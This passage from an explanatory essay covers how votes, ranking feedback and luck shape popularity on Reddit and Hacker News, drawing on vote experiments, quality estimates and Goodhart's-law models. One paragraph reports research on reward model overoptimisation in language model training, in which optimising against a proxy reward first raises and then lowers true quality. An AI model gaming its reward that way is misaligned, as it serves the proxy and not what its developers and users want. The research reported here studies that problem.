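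A parallel experiment with 96,486 Reddit comments had quite different results. A downvote lowered the final score by 37.4% on average, while an upvote did not raise the average significantly. (The paper's text gives a sample of 128,316, which appears to count the downvoted comments twice.)

| Study | Items | What determined the order | Effect of an upvote on the average final score | Effect of a downvote |
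|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | Comments on an unnamed site | Time | +25% | No significant change |
| Glenski and Weninger | Reddit posts | Votes and time | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Glenski and Weninger | Reddit comments | Votes | No significant change | −37.4% |

The studies' results differ most for comments. On the unnamed site, an upvote helped and a downvote did no lasting harm, whereas on Reddit a downvote did a lot of harm and an upvote barely helped. In their 2015 report, Glenski and colleagues found that downvotes hurt Reddit posts, contrary to the earlier study, and called the reason unclear. A year later, Glenski and Weninger pointed to how the sites display comments. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so in a large thread a single downvote could hide a new comment from readers who might have corrected an unfair vote. On the unnamed site,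 a downvoted comment stayed where it was, so readers could still upvote it.

This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that ranking by votes prevents the correction that readers would otherwise provide. But the researchers could not test it because they did not record where each comment stood in its thread. The sites also differed in other ways, such as whether users had lists of friends. The explanation also does not fully account for why the upvote helped so little on Reddit. Glenski and Weninger suggest that many of the comments were already easy to see because they were replies to prominent ones. Even so, social influence should have raised their scores.

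The 37.4% also calls for caution because the comment groups were uneven. The program was supposed to choose among the three treatments with equal probability, but the groups ranged from 28,952 comments without a vote to 35,704 with an upvote, a gap far too large to be chance. If more comments went missing from some groups than from others, the groups may not have been comparable to begin with. The groups of posts were almost equal in size, so the results for posts deserve more confidence.

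### The loop on Reddit's r/popular

The experiments with random votes show that a small push at the start changes the final score, but they don't show what happens in between. In an audit published in 2026, Chan and colleagues followed posts on r/popular, the Reddit feed of trending posts that looks the same to everybody. They recorded the top 100 posts every two minutes from 23 March 2022 to 8 February 2023 and analysed a random sample of 10,000 of the 134,661 posts they found. A post stayed in the top 100 for 6.1 hours on average.

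The researchers could not change the ranking or add comments themselves, so they matched moments when posts were similar in age, title, rank, time at that rank, and number and rate of comments, but differed in what happened next. For example, one post might climb five places while a similar one stayed put. They then compared the two posts over the following two minutes.

This let them test the loop in both directions, using comments instead of votes. Posts that had received more than 11 comments in the previous ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up, and about 12% lower odds of moving down, than similar posts with fewer comments. They also had about 18% higher odds of staying in the top ten, but there was little evidence of such an effect for the top 25 or top 50. In the other direction, moving up at least one place increased the rate of new comments by 8%, and moving up at least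 five places increased it by about 10%.

Each of these effects is modest, but a small advantage can add up over the about 180 two-minute intervals in a post's six hours on the feed. It is unclear how much, because posts also lose rank as they age during that time. Doubling a post's age was associated with about 39% lower odds of staying in the top 50.

Attention also fell with rank. For an otherwise typical post, the rate of ordinary comments declined fairly steadily from second place to about 80th, then dropped sharply. Readers gradually losing patience would not cause such a sudden drop. The way Reddit loads the feed may be responsible, but the audit does not establish the cause. A post in 85th place therefore has much less chance to climb than would be expected from its rank alone.

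Matching cannot rule out causes that nobody measured. If news breaks about the subject of a post, people may start commenting on it and voting for it at once, and it will climb even if the comments have no effect. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot claim causality. Their models also leave much of the variation unexplained. Oddly, with everything else in the model equal, a post with twice the score had about 48% lower odds of staying in the top 50. The researchers suspect an unmeasured factor. Of two posts with the same number of recent votes, the one with the higher total may be more likely to be past its peak.

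Which posts the loop favors depends on the signal that feeds it. On r/popular, a lively argument seems to help a post, whereas on Hacker News it can get a story demoted. News reports had accused social media companies of promoting antisocial content because it keeps people engaged. To test this, Chan and colleagues counted comments that a language model classified as toxic and comments that had been removed, presumably by moderators or bots.

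Posts that moved up at least one place received about 9% more of these undesired comments, but they also received about 8% more comments overall, and the proportion of undesired ones did not change significantly. A moderator whose community has a post near the top of the feed will have more undesired comments to deal with, mainly because there are more comments. A high proportion of undesired comments did not help posts climb. The only sign of a benefit was in the top ten, where posts with at least 31% undesired comments in the previous ten minutes had about 13% higher odds of staying. There was no comparable effect in the top 25 or top 50.

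## How well popularity matches votes under equal exposure

A ranking can contain a lot of luck and still put most good stories above most bad ones. Finding out how often this happens requires an estimate of each story's equal-exposure quality. Salganik and colleagues could measure song quality directly in MusicLab's independent condition. Stoddard could not control exposure on Hacker News or Reddit, and had to infer quality from the votes readers cast on the ordinary pages.

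Every ten minutes from 26 May to 6 June 2014, Stoddard recorded the position and votes of every story in Hacker News's main ranking and of the top 500 posts in several large subreddits.

Stoddard made one comparison without a model, using stories that entered the Hacker News ranking with exactly three upvotes within 30 minutes of submission. The formula gave these stories nearly the same hotness score, so the page each one started on depended mostly on how strong the competition was at that moment. Stories that started on the first page finished with a median of 35 points. The median was 5 for the second page and 4 for the third, because few readers look that far and a story there may never get the votes it needs to move up.

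Competition is not quite random, since it is probably weakest when fewer people are reading. Stoddard therefore controlled for the time and day of submission, and the advantage of starting on the front page remained.

### Estimating quality from biased votes

Stoddard had to estimate the quality of every story without knowing how many people saw it and chose not to vote. Researchers who study clicks on search results have the same problem. They often assume that the chance of a click equals the chance that someone looks at a given position multiplied by the chance that they click on the item once they have looked.

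Stoddard applied the same idea to votes. The model treats the number of votes a story gets in ten minutes as a draw from a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, with an average of

expected votes = exp(q + p + a × age + s × log(current score))

Here q is the story's quality, and p, a and s are the effects of its position, its age and the score that readers can see. The exponential turns the sum of these terms into a product, so each one multiplies the expected votes by some factor. Every position has its own p, so the effect of position can follow any pattern down the page.

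The model can separate quality from position because stories move around. Suppose that stories typically get three times as many votes in 10th place as in 30th. A story that gets six votes in ten minutes in 10th place then has the same estimated quality as one of the same age and score that gets two votes in 30th. A computer fits all the stories and positions together by searching for the values that make the recorded votes most likely. With those values, e^q is simply the votes a story received, divided by the votes a standard story would have received in the same positions, at the same ages and with the same visible scores. Estimated quality is thus a kind of upvote rate. (For Reddit, Stoddard also multiplied it by the share of upvotes among a post's votes minus the share of downvotes.)

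Hacker News has no true value of quality to compare these estimates with, so Stoddard tested the method on MusicLab. The test predicted how often people would download each song in the independent condition, using data from the eight worlds where visitors saw download counts. According to the conference version of the study, the predictions were about 10% too low, but by a similar proportion for every song, which hardly affects the order. They explained 80% of the variance in downloads.

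This is good evidence that the method can recover equal-exposure quality from biased votes. But MusicLab was an easier case than Hacker News. Each song had eight separate histories, so a song with bad luck in one could appear near the top in another. A Hacker News story has only one history and may spend all of it in a few neighbouring positions. Songs also don't go stale within a few hours.

On Hacker News, the model explained 65% of the variance in votes in intervals not used to fit it. Without the terms for age and visible score it explained 51%, and most of the improvement came from age. On r/news and r/pics, Stoddard dropped the score term because the fitted values implied that more people saw positions 200 to 300 than the top 50. This probably happened because position bias is hard to distinguish from social influence.

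### How closely scores followed quality

Stoddard used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the order of stories by estimated quality with their order by final score. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table also gives the correlation between estimated quality and views, which Stoddard estimated from the positions each story had occupied.

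| Site or community | Quality and final score | Quality and estimated views |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| r/videos | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| r/pics | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| r/news | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| MusicLab | 0.57 | 0.35 |

If quality and score followed a bell-shaped joint distribution, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen stories would be the better one about 80% of the time with a correlation of 0.80, and about 69% of the time with a correlation of 0.54. A coin toss would pick the better story half the time.

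Stoddard concluded that the most popular stories were mostly better than the less popular ones. Few mediocre stories became big hits, and few excellent ones ended with low scores. However, stories of similar quality often had very different scores. Salganik and colleagues had found much the same for songs.

Hacker News did better than Stoddard had expected, because readers who saw weak stories mostly didn't vote for them. Stoddard's concern was that, without downvotes, a weak story that reached the front page might stay there and keep collecting votes. The data partly support this, since quality and views were much less correlated on Hacker News than on Reddit.

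The correlations may be somewhat too high because the same votes count towards both a story's estimated quality and its final score, so a few lucky votes raise both. A cleaner test would take the quality estimate from a separate group of readers. The relationship is clearly stronger than in MusicLab only for Hacker News and r/todayilearned, although Stoddard described it as stronger on the two sites generally. The figure for r/news is about the same as MusicLab's, and the one for r/worldnews is lower.

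One can also object to using votes under equal exposure as the standard. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) argued in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* that there is no reason to assume people judge better when they can't see each other's votes. They ran two short online courses, one in programming and one in art. In each course, ten participants explained their answers and others voted on the explanations. Some voters saw the current totals, with the explanations sorted by votes, while others saw a random order and no totals. New participants then learned from the two explanations with the most votes.

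Participants reported learning more from the explanations chosen with visible votes than from those chosen with hidden votes or those the researchers, as experts, had picked. Their test scores were also higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Outside professors who graded the explanations found no difference between those chosen with visible and with hidden votes. The result is therefore modest. Voters also had only ten explanations to look through at a time, so good ones were unlikely to be overlooked. Still, the result suggests that a gap between popularity and equal-exposure quality does not always make a ranking worse.

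No later study seems to have repeated Stoddard's test on a live aggregator. The much more recent audit of r/popular by Chan and colleagues relates rank to comments and votes but doesn't estimate quality. The test could be repeated on Hacker News, because Social Protocols, a group that experiments with collective ranking, built a copy of the front page that shows each story's upvote rate. For now, the best figures still describe two weeks in 2014, before Reddit stopped publishing its code and began to personalise more of its feeds.

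### The stories that never got a chance

Stoddard's most important caveat is that the analysis leaves out most submissions. Most submissions to Hacker News never reached the main ranking, and of the roughly 1,500 that did, the model covered only 750 after further filtering. On r/pics, about a quarter of the pictures reached the top 100, and the rest had too few observations to estimate their quality.

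Stoddard suggested that popularity comes in two stages. Many stories disappear soon after submission, whether or not they are good. Among those that get a reasonable amount of attention, the more popular ones tend to be better. The correlation of 0.80 applies only to this second stage. Including the stories that disappeared early could lower it if many were good, or raise it if most were spam or dull. Stoddard thought a number of them were probably good.

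The first stage has probably become harder to pass on Hacker News, because the number of posts has grown while the front page still holds 30. Pith and Pip, a copywriting firm, counted 384,871 posts in the year to November 2025, or more than 1,000 a day, compared with roughly 400 a day in Stoddard's data.

Eric Gilbert, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, studied reposted links after students complained that links they had posted on Reddit without success later did well for somebody else. His 2013 study of popular pictures found that 52% had been posted at least once before the posting that succeeded, Nieman Lab reported. Gilbert attributed this to *underprovision*, meaning that too many users rely on others to vote.

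The 52% figure covers only pictures that eventually became popular, so it leaves out any good ones that nobody reposted. Suppose that every posting of a good picture has the same chance of success, and that after each failure there is an 80% chance that someone tries again. For 52% of the successes to be reposts, 65% of first postings would have to fail, and about 27% of good pictures would never become popular. If people always tried again, 52% of first postings would fail and every good picture would eventually become popular.

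The first and second postings may also have differed. Gilbert found that most reposts had a new title but kept most of the original words, so if titles were the explanation, the mechanism would have to be subtle. Time of day and choice of subreddit could matter too. Erik Martin, Reddit's general manager at the time, added that links posted by bots rarely do well until a human posts them, and that some political communities filter out biased titles. Martin saw no great problem for readers, saying that "the truly remarkable stuff doesn't have a problem". That fits the MusicLab results, but posts that are good without being remarkable may still be overlooked.

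Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, examined every Reddit post from August 2014 and found that roughly 52% ended with a score of 1 or less. This figure is easily confused with Gilbert's 52%, but it covers all posts rather than popular ones. Many of these low-scoring posts may have deserved no better, so Olson's count shows how much Reddit's voters pass over but not how much of it was good.

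### Reposts as second chances

Gilbert's pictures eventually became popular, and Stoddard pointed out that reposting had therefore corrected some of the ranking's mistakes. To see whether reposting does this more generally, Stoddard studied 61,110 YouTube videos from 2012 that users had submitted to r/videos. Stoddard could not use votes to estimate quality over such a long period, so he used YouTube views instead.

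Users submitted 11,297 of the videos more than once. Videos with over a million views were submitted 3.6 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for all videos. Stoddard counted a post as popular if it was in the top 10% by score, which took only 23 points. Among popular videos with over a million views, 41% became popular through a later submission, compared with 24% of popular videos with fewer views.

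So reposting helps some overlooked videos, mainly those already well known elsewhere. About four in five of the videos were submitted only once. If a good video by an unknown maker is posted at a bad hour, it stays overlooked unless someone happens to find it and post it again. Reposting also gives mediocre links more chances to get lucky. YouTube views are a weak measure of quality, because YouTube has popularity feedback loops of its own. Reddit could also have caused some of the views, but Stoddard thought this unlikely because YouTube was so much larger.

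### When following the crowd helps

In Stoddard's results, votes sort stories fairly well even though they are so prone to luck. This is partly because a lucky lead lasts only when stories are close in quality, as in Analytis and colleagues' two-story example.

In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) asked people to pick the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. People chose the first answer 52% of the time when they knew nothing about the order, and 59% of the time when the researchers told them it was the more popular answer, although the order was random.

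In the researchers' model, some people take the first answer whatever it is, some guess, and the rest choose the answer closer to their own estimate. A worse answer can stay on top indefinitely if it wins more than half of all choices while there. If nobody guesses, the 59% implies 18% of people take the first answer automatically. A worse answer can then keep its lead if at least 39% of the others prefer it on its merits. Without the popularity label, it would need about 48%. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that such a threshold may explain why luck mattered most for MusicLab's middling songs.

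With many items, popularity can not only preserve a correct order but also lead people to better items than they would find by themselves. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues studied this in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2017), using a simulated market in which people pick one item at a time. Every item has a quality between 0 and 1, which determines how likely people are to pick it when they can't see its popularity. This is essentially equal-exposure quality.

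The model has two settings. *Popularity bias* is the probability that a person picks by popularity instead of quality. *Exploration cost*, α, determines how strongly the popularity-based picks concentrate on the top of the ranking, because the chance of picking an item is proportional to 1 / rank^α. When α is 0, these picks are spread evenly across all items. With 1,000 items, the top item gets about 13% of them when α is 1 and about 61% when α is 2.

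If everyone picks by quality, the average quality of the picked items is 2/3, because people favour good items but still pick many mediocre ones. If everyone picks by popularity, the average is only 1/2, the same as for random picks, because the ranking reflects only which items happened to be picked early. A mixture can do better than either, because the people who pick by quality gradually sort the ranking, which helps the people who follow it pick better items. With a perfectly sorted ranking and an exploration cost of 1, the followers' picks would have an average quality of about 0.87.

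Too much popularity bias spoils this, because too few people are left to correct the ranking and early noise reinforces itself. A high exploration cost has a similar effect, since the followers mostly choose whichever items took the lead first. When the exploration cost is very low, the followers pick almost at random and lower the average.

The 2017 preprint found the highest average quality at an exploration cost of 1 and a popularity bias of about 0.4. For the published version, Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) ran the simulation for 100 million picks instead of one million, and the best popularity bias fell to about 0.3. Popularity bias now helped only in a narrow range of costs around 1. At lower costs, and at a cost of 3, average quality was highest with no popularity bias. Even in the favourable case, if three in ten people followed a perfect ranking, average quality would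 rise only from 0.67 to about 0.73.

In *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*, Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022) came to a very different view of concentrating attention strongly on the top ranks. In their model, each person looks at a handful of items and picks the best. Popularity affects only which items people look at, again in proportion to 1 / rank^α. They asked how many items each person must compare for the popularity order to match the quality order in the long run.

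If people see items at random, comparing two is enough. When α is between 0 and 1, which the researchers call the harmful regime, the number people need to compare grows without limit as the catalogue gets larger. For 100 films and an α of around 0.5, they would have to compare at least nine. In the benign regime, where α is above 1, comparing a small number is enough for a catalogue of any size, although the best item may take nearly the whole market.

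Mild popularity bias can be worse than strong bias. Suppose each person compares two films, and the second-best film has taken the lead by chance. With mild bias, each of the top two is usually shown with a weaker film and wins. The leader appears in more of these easy comparisons, so it stays ahead. With strong bias, nearly everyone sees the top two together and chooses the better one, which soon takes the lead.

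The two models give different results for strong concentration mainly because they make different assumptions about how people treat top-ranked items. Ciampaglia and colleagues' followers take a popular item without judging it, so concentrating them at the top amplifies mistakes, whereas Gaeta and colleagues' users always judge what they see, so concentrating them there leads them to compare the best candidates. When Gaeta and colleagues added naive users who take the most popular item, the benefits shrank. If at least half of all users are naive, no amount of comparison by the others can guarantee the right order. Even 1% can be enough to keep the second-best of 100 items in first place if the other users compare ten random items each, though that mistake would matter little to readers.

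Real readers probably include both kinds. In Krumme and colleagues' reanalysis of MusicLab, popularity affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded them afterwards, which is closer to Gaeta and colleagues' assumption. Hacker News readers who upvote a story for its title are closer to the followers. Neither model includes time decay, and both describe where a ranking settles after a very large number of choices, whereas a story has only a few hours on a front page.

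How a site uses its votes also matters. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* used MusicLab data to simulate a site that ranks songs by their estimated quality and appeal as well as their download counts. Showing visitors the counts on this site increased total downloads, because the crowd then reinforced a better order. In another simulation, *The role of luck in the success of social media influencers* found that giving unpopular creators slightly more visibility made fair outcomes more likely for the better creators and slightly less likely for the worst.

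Most of the errors in these models are random, so over many stories they favour no particular kind. *The Few-get-richer* (Germano, Gómez and Le Mens, 2019) describes a systematic one. Suppose a list has three left-leaning news sources and 17 right-leaning ones, with equal numbers of readers loyal to each side and some who have no preference. The left-leaning readers concentrate their clicks on three sources, which rise to the top and collect clicks from the indifferent readers too. As a group, the three can attract more traffic than 17 left-leaning sources would in a list of the same length. On a news aggregator, this could favour a rare topic with a loyal following over an equally well-liked topic with many submissions. The effect may be weaker there than in the model, because readers can upvote every story they like instead of choosing one.

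## Why the highest scores overstate quality the most

Stoddard's correlations describe how well votes order all the stories that reached the ranking, but visitors to a front page see only the few with the highest scores. Those stories tend to be lucky as well as good, an effect Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart. Luck can inflate a score even when nobody games the vote, and a little algebra shows by how much.

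Leaving age aside, suppose that

score = quality + error

Quality here means equal-exposure quality. The error covers everything else that moved the votes, such as a quiet hour or a few keen readers on the new page. Both average zero, so a positive error means good luck. The score in this model is closer to the logarithm of a vote count than to the count itself, because Stoddard's model multiplies quality by exposure, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

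Suppose also that quality and error are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Their variances, the squares of their standard deviations, measure how widely they spread. To find the expected quality of a story with score v, look for the fraction k that makes the remainder, quality − k × score, uncorrelated with the score. The covariance of quality with the score is var(quality), because the error is independent of quality. The covariance of k × score with the score is k × (var(quality) + var(error)). The remainder is uncorrelated with the score when these two are equal. With normal distributions it is then also independent of the score, so it averages zero whatever the score is. This gives

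expected quality given score v = v × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

If quality and error both have a variance of 1, a story with a score of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is luck. If the variance of the error is 4 instead, the same story's expected quality is only 0.6. The overstatement grows in proportion to the score, so it is largest at the top, while scores below average understate quality. A higher score still means higher expected quality, but a story's lead in score overstates its expected lead in quality.

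In this model, the fraction k is the square of the correlation between quality and score. Converting Stoddard's rank correlations gives a k of about two-thirds for Hacker News and a little under a third for r/worldnews. The correlations are probably somewhat too high, so these values of k are too.

### What selection does to the front page

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options it averages about 2.0, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

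The overstatement shrinks when the options really differ in quality. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the expected disappointment with three options falls to 0.54 (corrected from 0.22) if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart. So a top-ranked story probably deserves its place if it is far better than its rivals, but luck plays a large part when many stories are nearly equal.

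Many stories compete for the few places on a front page. The table shows what happens when a site picks the 30 highest-scoring stories from 1,000 whose quality has a variance of 1.

| | Error variance 1 | Error variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the 30 selected stories | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| Their average quality | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| How many of the 30 best stories they include | about 11 | about 5 |

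A page with the 30 best stories would have an average quality of about 2.3. The errors average zero over all 1,000 stories, but selecting the highest scores favors stories that had good luck, and most equally good stories with bad luck score too low to be selected. Even so, both pages are far better than a random one, whose average quality would be zero.

The highest scores overstate quality even more when some scores are noisier than others. Neyman (2023), in *How Much Do You Believe Your Results?*, imagines 2,000 medical trials of treatments whose quality has a standard deviation of 1. Half the trials have an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the other half an error with a standard deviation of 3. The noisy trials produce nearly all the top results, although their treatments are no better. The best estimate of a treatment's quality is a tenth of the measured result for a noisy trial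 and half of it for the others. Someone who knows which trials are noisy can discount their results more, which is the idea behind shrinking uncertain scores.

When someone doesn't know how noisy a trial was, a higher result can imply lower quality. In Neyman's example, a result of 2.5 implies an expected quality of about 0.64, but a result of 4.5 implies only about 0.52, because such a high number probably came from a noisy trial. Above that, expected quality slowly rises again. When Neyman let the noise vary without an upper limit, expected quality peaked at a result of about 2.8 and kept falling for higher results.

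### When the error has the heavier tail

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution this happens so fast that fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above average reach five. Extreme values become rare more slowly in a heavy-tailed distribution. If values twice as large are eight times rarer, for example, about half of those that reach 4 also reach 5. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a tail as heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

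If quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high score usually comes partly from each, just as two strangers whose heights add up to four metres are probably both tall. If either has a heavy tail, a very high score probably comes almost entirely from the one with the heavier tail. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two strangers together own a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it.

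El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked this out for several pairs of distributions, assuming that the error is independent of the goal. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarise the pattern. Selection stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail. As the tail of the error gets heavier relative to the goal's, selection becomes useless and then harmful. They note that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions. With quality as the goal, four of the cases are:

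| Quality | Error | As selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with the heavier tail | Power law | Scores track quality ever more closely |
| Normal | Normal | Expected quality keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential | Expected quality rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | Expected quality rises, then falls back to the average of all items |

(A power law is a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution.)

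Stricter selection can lower average quality even when the error has nothing to do with quality. Suppose a page takes every story with a score of at least 10, and errors above any high level average one and a half times that level, as they do for one power law. A story with a quality of 1 needs an error of at least 9 to make the page. Such errors average 13.5, so its score averages 14.5. A story with a quality of 0 needs an error of at least 10, so its score averages 15. The worse stories on the page therefore tend to have higher scores, and raising the minimum score removes a larger share of the better ones.

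The same effect appears in a simpler example. Imagine 1,000 stories whose scores equal their quality, except that ten random ones go viral and gain 10 points. Those ten take the top ten places, but their average quality is zero. The next 20 stories are the best of the rest, and their average quality is about 2.4.

If the error is independent of quality, even the strictest selection does no worse on average than picking stories at random, but it can do worse if the two are related. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the worst items have the heaviest-tailed errors, and expected quality falls without limit as selection gets stricter. On a news site, this would require the worst stories to be the most prone to enormous strokes of luck. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines two other kinds of dependence. When quality and error are jointly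 normal and quality varies more than the error, expected quality keeps rising however the two are correlated. But in an example where large errors go with low quality, selection drove quality to its minimum, and did so faster when the error had a lighter tail. The effect of strict selection therefore depends on how error and quality are related, as well as on how heavy the tails are.

These theorems describe what happens as selection gets ever stricter, and the point at which it becomes harmful varies widely. When quality is bounded and the error follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that selecting less than the top 14% is risky at a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal. A page that shows 30 stories out of 1,000 selects only the top 3%. But in one of their examples, where quality and error both have power-law tails and the error is small, selection became harmful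 only at around the top one in four million.

Researchers have measured such a rise and fall in AI training. Developers often improve a language model by optimising its answers against a reward model, a second model that learns from comparisons which answers people prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised answers against a small model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Independent normal errors would have produced a steady rise, so they mainly blamed extremal Goodhart: optimisation produces answers unlike those the small model learned from. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same problem in methods that train no separate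 reward model. Developers often penalise a model for straying too far from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty gives no guarantee against heavy-tailed errors, although the two open reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons help, but they found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, showed that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement takes far more data.

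### Does vote feedback make errors heavy-tailed?

Vote feedback plausibly gives the error in a news aggregator's scores a heavy tail, but this is an inference, because nobody seems to have measured that tail.

The highest scores overstate quality the most mainly because luck compounds, as votes raise a story's position and a higher position brings more votes. If a lucky story gains 50% at each of ten steps, it ends up with about 58 times as many votes as it would otherwise have had. If the same gains were added instead of multiplied, it would have six times as many. Multiplying many random factors typically produces a heavy-tailed distribution. Glenski and Weninger's Reddit experiment is consistent with this explanation, since a random upvote helped mainly posts that did well.

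El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that feedback loops could produce heavy-tailed errors. They simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has shown before. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the system underestimated this shift in preferences, but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure gave a satisfaction of 986, while the best version gave 56,539. The errors looked heavy-tailed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this simple example as compelling evidence, and it concerns choosing an algorithm, not a story.

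A good counterargument is that quality compounds too. A better story wins more votes from each new group of readers, so its lead also multiplies. If quality and luck both multiply the votes, as in Stoddard's model, their logarithms add. If those logarithms are normally distributed, expected quality keeps rising with the vote count, however skewed the counts are. Huge vote counts alone therefore don't show that selection has become harmful. For that to happen, luck would have to produce extremes more readily than quality does.

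Time decay also limits how long luck can compound, and neither Stoddard's results nor MusicLab's suggest that harm is common. But Stoddard estimated quality from the same votes that produced the scores, so a story that succeeded through extraordinary luck could look like a good one. MusicLab avoided this problem by measuring quality separately, but 48 songs in eight worlds are too few to show what happens to the luckiest song in a thousand.

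## What clicks, comments and votes leave out

Even if a site could remove all luck from its scores, so that they matched equal-exposure quality exactly, the scores would still count only the people who voted. Readers might, on reflection, endorse a different set of stories, and so might the people who wrote the site's guidelines. The size of the difference depends partly on what voters look at before they vote and partly on whether people click on what they value.

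### Voting without reading

In *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger recruited 309 registered Reddit users and used a browser extension to log every click, page load and vote they made on the site between August 2015 and July 2016. Votes made up less than 1% of interactions for about half of these users. Scores therefore mostly reflect the taste of people who vote a lot, which may differ from that of other readers.

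The participants voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of the time without first opening the post or its comments. Of those who voted, 31% opened the post or its comments before less than a fifth of their votes, while 17% did so before at least four-fifths. Frequent voters were no more likely than occasional ones to vote on something they hadn't opened.

The 73% figure probably overstates how many votes were uninformed. The extension could not detect whether someone had already read an article elsewhere, and in some subreddits the title is nearly the whole post. The participants were also volunteers, and Hacker News readers may behave differently. But even if the true figure were half as high, more than a third of votes would be based on the title alone.

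Glenski and colleagues concluded that voting probably depends heavily on the headline. If 73 of a story's 100 upvotes came from people who saw only the title, a title that drew 40% more votes from such people would add about 29 votes. An article good enough to double the votes from people who opened it would add 27. Correcting for exposure would not help, as with Graham's Fluff Principle.

Short items also have an advantage among people who read before they vote. Suppose a picture and an essay go up at the same moment, and 30 people an hour open each one and like it enough to upvote it. The picture's votes arrive within seconds. The essay takes half an hour to read, so after an hour it has 15 votes and the picture has 30. Under the Hacker News formula, the essay has about 57% of the picture's score. Under Reddit's classic formula, it ranks as if it were more than three and a half hours older.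 The picture's early lead tends to grow. Some of the essay's readers will also never return to the site to vote.

Votes may get less informative as people tire. For participants who typically browsed for more than 53 minutes at a time, posts upvoted late in a session went on to gain less than posts upvoted early. Glenski and colleagues suggest cognitive fatigue as the cause but could not rule out others.

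Clicks and watch time are easier to collect than votes and usually take even less thought. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026), which proposes a framework and has no new experiment, argues that quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person. This makes them easier to predict, so an algorithm trained to predict behaviour will learn mostly from them.

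### When more use means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only what they do. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might reasonably refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will take it away.

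Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts to the current item. If the item appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If the item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Spending time on the platform also means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

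A visit has two phases. During the first, the reflective self is interested and gains v − W per item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. During the second, it has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

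If the expected net value is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The table gives examples with v = 1.3 and W = 1.

| Content | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Interest lasts 10 items, no moreishness | 10 | 3 |
| Interest lasts 10 items, p = 0.5 | 11 | 2 |
| Interest lasts 10 items, p = 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| Interest lasts 13 items, no moreishness | 13 | 3.9 |

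A platform that lengthens visits from 10 items to 13 might have made its users better off by 0.9 or wiped out everything they gained from visiting. It can't tell which from visit length alone. If it keeps raising p because that seems to be working, engagement grows until p passes 0.75, and then the user quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

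Moreishness is not always bad, because tempting content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value per item is 1.3 + 0.4p instead of a constant 1.3. As p rises from 0 to 0.5, the average visit lengthens from 10 items to 11 and its net value rises from 3 to 4. As p rises further, visits keep getting longer but their net value falls, reaching zero when the average visit is about 16.5 items. Engagement therefore rises with value at first but keeps rising after value starts to fall, much as in extremal Goodhart.

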